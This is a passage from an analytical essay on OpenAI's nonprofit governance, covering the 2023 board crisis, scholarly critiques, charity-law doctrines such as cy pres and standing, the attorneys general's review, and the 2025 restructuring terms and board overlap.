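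Later events suggest that the objection proves less than OpenAI claimed. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped-profit company with an uncapped one. OpenAI then removed the caps in 2025 but left the nonprofit with the right to appoint the company's directors, and by May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion. So investors would accept a charity's control, at least once they could keep all their profits. They may also have concluded from the events of 2023 that the charity was unlikely to use its power against them again.

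### Other scholars' explanations

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies whose shares are widely held. Each shareholder in such a company has too small a vote to feel responsible for the outcome, so even well-meaning ones will sell to a bidder who promises higher profits by behaving worse. Managers anticipate such bids and drop their social commitments before one arrives. The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, which OpenAI did thoroughly.

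The chapter argues that OpenAI was guarding against the wrong people. It had given large financial interests to its employees and to Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can only vote, sue or sell, but these superstakeholders could also withdraw labour and computing that OpenAI could not replace. This point adds to Chan Loui's account, which puts more weight on the size of the investment. Thrive and other investors also lobbied for Altman, but they could not have taken away OpenAI's staff. The chapter also suggests that a board with no shareholders to talk to may have had little sense of how the staff would react, though it acknowledges that this is speculation.

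The chapter's remedies include tying part of employees' pay to safety results and borrowing from lenders who accept lower returns for the sake of the mission. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that the harm may appear long after the shares have been paid out, and that few lenders accept such terms.

Fan and Nguyen put more of the blame on conflicts of interest and dependence on big technology companies. They also think OpenAI's unusual structure should have worried people from the beginning, since Altman and Musk had little time for it and little experience of running nonprofits. They want corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The advantage of a legal requirement is that investors could not bargain the committee away. But it is not clear that this would have helped in November 2023. WilmerHale found that product safety was not the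 reason for the firing, and a committee would have faced the same letter from employees.

Most critics expect a board like OpenAI's to do too little because it gives in to financial pressure. Fried and Reiter think it may also do too much, since its members choose their own successors and answer to nobody with money at risk. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let a self-appointing group of directors protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales in Israel by not renewing a licence there. Unilever faced boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states, and then gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble" because the directors hurt the investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

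Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, Altman came back, most of the directors left, and Murati and Sutskever later started competing companies. Part of this comparison is weak. Fried and Reiter say that the directors acted at least partly over safety, which WilmerHale's finding contradicts, although they allow that the real motives may have been different. The investors also recovered quickly, as the $80 billion sale three months later shows, and two companies are a small sample. (Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) But the argument that the firing was self-defeating does not depend on the motive, because the directors wanted a chief executive they could supervise, and Altman returned while most of them lost their seats.

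Anthropic has a "kill switch" against this kind of outcome, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove the people who protect its mission. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes those people less able to protect the mission. OpenAI could not easily have copied it, because the people protecting its mission were directors of a charity, and they cannot put the charity's purpose first if investors can dismiss them for doing so.

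## Who can protect the charity when its board cannot

By March 2024, most of the directors who had fired Altman were gone. That month, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that protecting the charity's interests was likely to be "a heroic task" because others stood to make so much money. They expected state and federal regulators to struggle, since their budgets were depleted, but thought it essential that "some government authority remain alert".

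### Dissolving the charity or changing its purpose

The three authors saw two ways for a reconstituted board to free the company from the charity. It could dissolve the charity, as some observers had suggested, or change the charitable purpose to suit the for-profit. Regulators would normally have some oversight of either step.

Neither course would let the board give the charity's existing assets to investors. Federal tax law requires an exempt charity in Delaware to state in its certificate where its assets will go if it closes. Whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another 501(c)(3) organisation, or to a government for public purposes. So if the board had dissolved the nonprofit, its stake in OpenAI, or the money from selling that stake, would have gone to another charity or a public body.

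Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to its existing purpose. If the board had amended the certificate to adopt a different purpose, it would normally have needed a court's permission before spending the assets the charity already had on that new purpose.

### Whether OpenAI had grounds for a new purpose

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed something close to the second course. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Chan Loui and Horwitz responded two months later by applying the rule of cy pres ("as near as possible"). It allows a court to change a charity's purpose only if that purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then only to something close to the original.

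They quickly rejected three of the four grounds. They wrote that ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs to pursue it, but OpenAI was arguing that it had too little capital. The fourth ground is impracticability, which they called ill-defined and which courts rarely apply. They doubted that investors' dislike of the nonprofit's control would meet it.

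The possibility that OpenAI's purpose is impossible to achieve may deserve more attention than they gave it. In *Profit or Purpose?*, an April 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast interview with Chan Loui, the journalist Bethany McLean pointed out that other companies were already moving ahead. If OpenAI shut down, she said, it would be "a blip", and AGI would arrive anyway. If so, one charity can hardly "ensure" a good outcome. Chan Loui answered that the law would then require the closest available substitute. She suggested separating the nonprofit from OpenAI completely and giving it fair value for its assets. It could then support whichever developer it trusted most, perhaps Anthropic.

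OpenAI's plan would have had trouble at this second stage too. Chan Loui and Horwitz accepted that the nonprofit did not have to remain the parent company, but they wanted it to receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control, and enough cash to operate. They also wanted it to have an independent board and to monitor, evaluate and report on AI companies, including OpenAI. They wrote that grants for health care and education do a lot of good but have little to do with AGI.

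OpenAI seems to have held that cy pres did not apply, because it was changing the nonprofit's activities and not its purpose. Chan Loui called this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but thought it failed here because the nonprofit's main activity was overseeing how the company developed AGI. The certificate mentions "conducting and/or funding" AI research, which is not quite the same as oversight, so a nonprofit that gave up control and paid for outside safety research might have stayed within its purpose. One that paid for schools would have found this much harder to argue.

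The history of the wording supports her case, though. She told the podcast that OpenAI adopted it in 2020, just after creating the for-profit, and that someone had told her this was a deliberate response to incidents in which people had taken risks. If her date is right, this purpose already bound the directors when they fired Altman.

### Who can enforce the purpose

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the clearest authority. Delaware's attorney general has authority over the nonprofit's purpose and governance because it is incorporated there, and California's has authority because the charity has assets and operations in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

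Both can investigate, object to a transaction and go to court. Chan Loui told the podcast that an attorney general can also "fire the board" and appoint new directors, although in practice this would probably mean asking a judge to do it. Chan Loui said "I think so" when the economist Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host, asked whether the attorney general could appoint anyone at all.

Whether they will use these powers depends partly on politics. Chan Loui described Delaware as usually hands-off and was somewhat surprised when it filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. California is normally aggressive in protecting charitable assets, but its attorney general is elected, and OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, could threaten to leave the state.

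The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption if the charity breaks the conditions of that exemption. This seems a poor way to protect the nonprofit, which would bear the penalty itself. Courts can refuse a change of purpose or order a remedy, but only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring the case, asks them to.

Standing is the main difficulty for everyone except the attorneys general. Musk, an early donor and former director, sued, arguing that a nonprofit cannot abandon its original mandate. Zingales understood that a donor like Musk needs to show a clear bargain attached to the gift, and thought Musk's lawyers had not found one. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he owned a competitor. Delaware's attorney general warned the court that both sides had paid too little attention to the public's interest.

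Musk also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. Zingales thought this set a minimum price, and Chan Loui agreed that the board would have to explain why the charity should accept less. The offer may have done more for the charity than Musk's lawsuit, which sought $150 billion and which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general have authority over the charity whether or not a donor wins in court.

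Zingales thought early employees might have a better claim. Chan Loui had said that Brockman once offered ten AI researchers much less than Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted because they cared about how AI was developed. They had in effect donated part of their salaries. She thought the employees might be able to argue misrepresentation, but knew of little precedent.

She was more interested in "special-interest standing", which courts rarely grant. If the attorneys general lack the resources or political will to act, a court can let a group with a strong interest in the charity's purpose, such as former employees or a foundation concerned with AI safety, sue on the public's behalf.

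### What a director risks

Zingales then asked Chan Loui what would happen to him personally if he sat on the nonprofit's board and violated his duty. She said the attorney general could remove him and people could sue him, and she thought he might face penalties. When he pointed out that directors have insurance, she agreed that they probably did.

"What is this business of fiduciary duty if there is no penalty?" he asked. "No teeth, right?" she replied. She said she tells anyone joining a board to check the insurance first, though it probably would not cover a director who had been "totally negligent".

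Directors therefore face little financial risk if they neglect the charity's purpose, and they can lose more by acting on it. Toner and McCauley lost their seats within days of firing Altman, and they would probably have kept them if they had done nothing.

### How the nonprofit kept control

The attorneys general did stay alert. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, two months before OpenAI published its plan, and later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California requested documents. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

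In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board had decided this after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and engagement with both attorneys general. Jennings's office credits its own "engagement and prompting", along with Bonta's. Chan Loui did not know what had changed OpenAI's mind, and public pressure had grown that spring. But the attorneys general also benefited from OpenAI's deadline. OpenAI risked having to return $20 billion to investors if it did not restructure by the end of the year, so a court case could have been very expensive just by causing a delay.

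Chan Loui asked the next day, in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" The nonprofit would stop managing the company as its general partner and become one shareholder among several. She thought this could work if the nonprofit had special rights over safety that did not depend on how many shares it owned. She also wanted a stricter definition of independence, experts who worked for the board, and perhaps some directors chosen by an outside body. Her biggest question, which came from the 2023 firing, was whether the board would get "full and candid information" about how the company was developing its technology.

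The October 2025 terms included much of what she wanted. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. The company must also give the nonprofit the services and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what those are.

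The terms on independence are weaker. Most of the company's directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. This test is broader than OpenAI's old equity test, but the company's own board decides who passes it, and no outside body chooses any directors.

The agreement partly addresses Chan Loui and Horwitz's worry about regulators' budgets. The nonprofit must pay for experts whom California's attorney general hires to review major changes, and senior people from the company must be available to meet with his office every quarter.

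The nonprofit also has far more money than the $19 million Chan Loui wrote about. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, it began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion. Hiring has been slower, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that by the middle of that year the nonprofit had a finance chief and a director of operations but still no executive director.

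### Whether this still amounts to control

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit controls the business and that both have the same mission. It calls this "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Jennings argues more specifically that the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, that it can remove them, and that safety comes before profit.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the company is "illusory", because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The board's firing of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but he was reinstated after five days, so it does not help OpenAI's case much.

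Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) is more useful because it compares the terms one by one. It calls them a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier power to manage the company. The mission now has to come first only on safety and security matters, and not, for example, when the company lobbies governments. The nonprofit has also lost its special right to govern AGI. It will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the charity its own reason to prefer speed.

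The main concern in the statement is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. When OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

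If nobody has left, the nonprofit now has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control. Taylor chairs both boards. OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year it would have two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment fulfilled that promise. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

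### Whether a board could fire the chief executive again

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman themselves. The nonprofit's formal power now comes from a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The overlap between the two boards makes dismissal formally easier, since nine people could make the decision as company directors without replacing anyone.

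As directors of the company, however, they would have a different duty. They must put the mission first on safety and security, but on everything else they must weigh it against shareholders' interests. If a future board wanted to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusted, as the 2023 board did, it would have to show that withholding information from directors is a safety problem, or else consider what the dismissal would cost investors. The safety argument seems reasonable for a company developing AGI, but the agreement does not settle it.

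Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. This is not much of a threat yet. The nonprofit owns about 26 percent of the shares, and Transformer puts the combined holding of employees and investors other than Microsoft at around 47 percent. If each share carries one vote, those employees and investors would need Microsoft's support to reach two-thirds against the nonprofit's opposition. The nonprofit's protection will weaken if new investment reduces its stake.

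The more immediate obstacle is who sits on the board. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* concluded in May 2025 that a future board could "in theory" fire the company's leaders again, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely by gaining much tighter control of the board. That is a journalist's judgement and hard to verify, but Altman is himself a director of the nonprofit, and most of the other directors joined after his return.

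A board could also give the power away. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit's directors decide whether it gives up its special shares. They must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before they agree to a change of control, but the agreement does not require his consent. If he objected, he would have to go to court.
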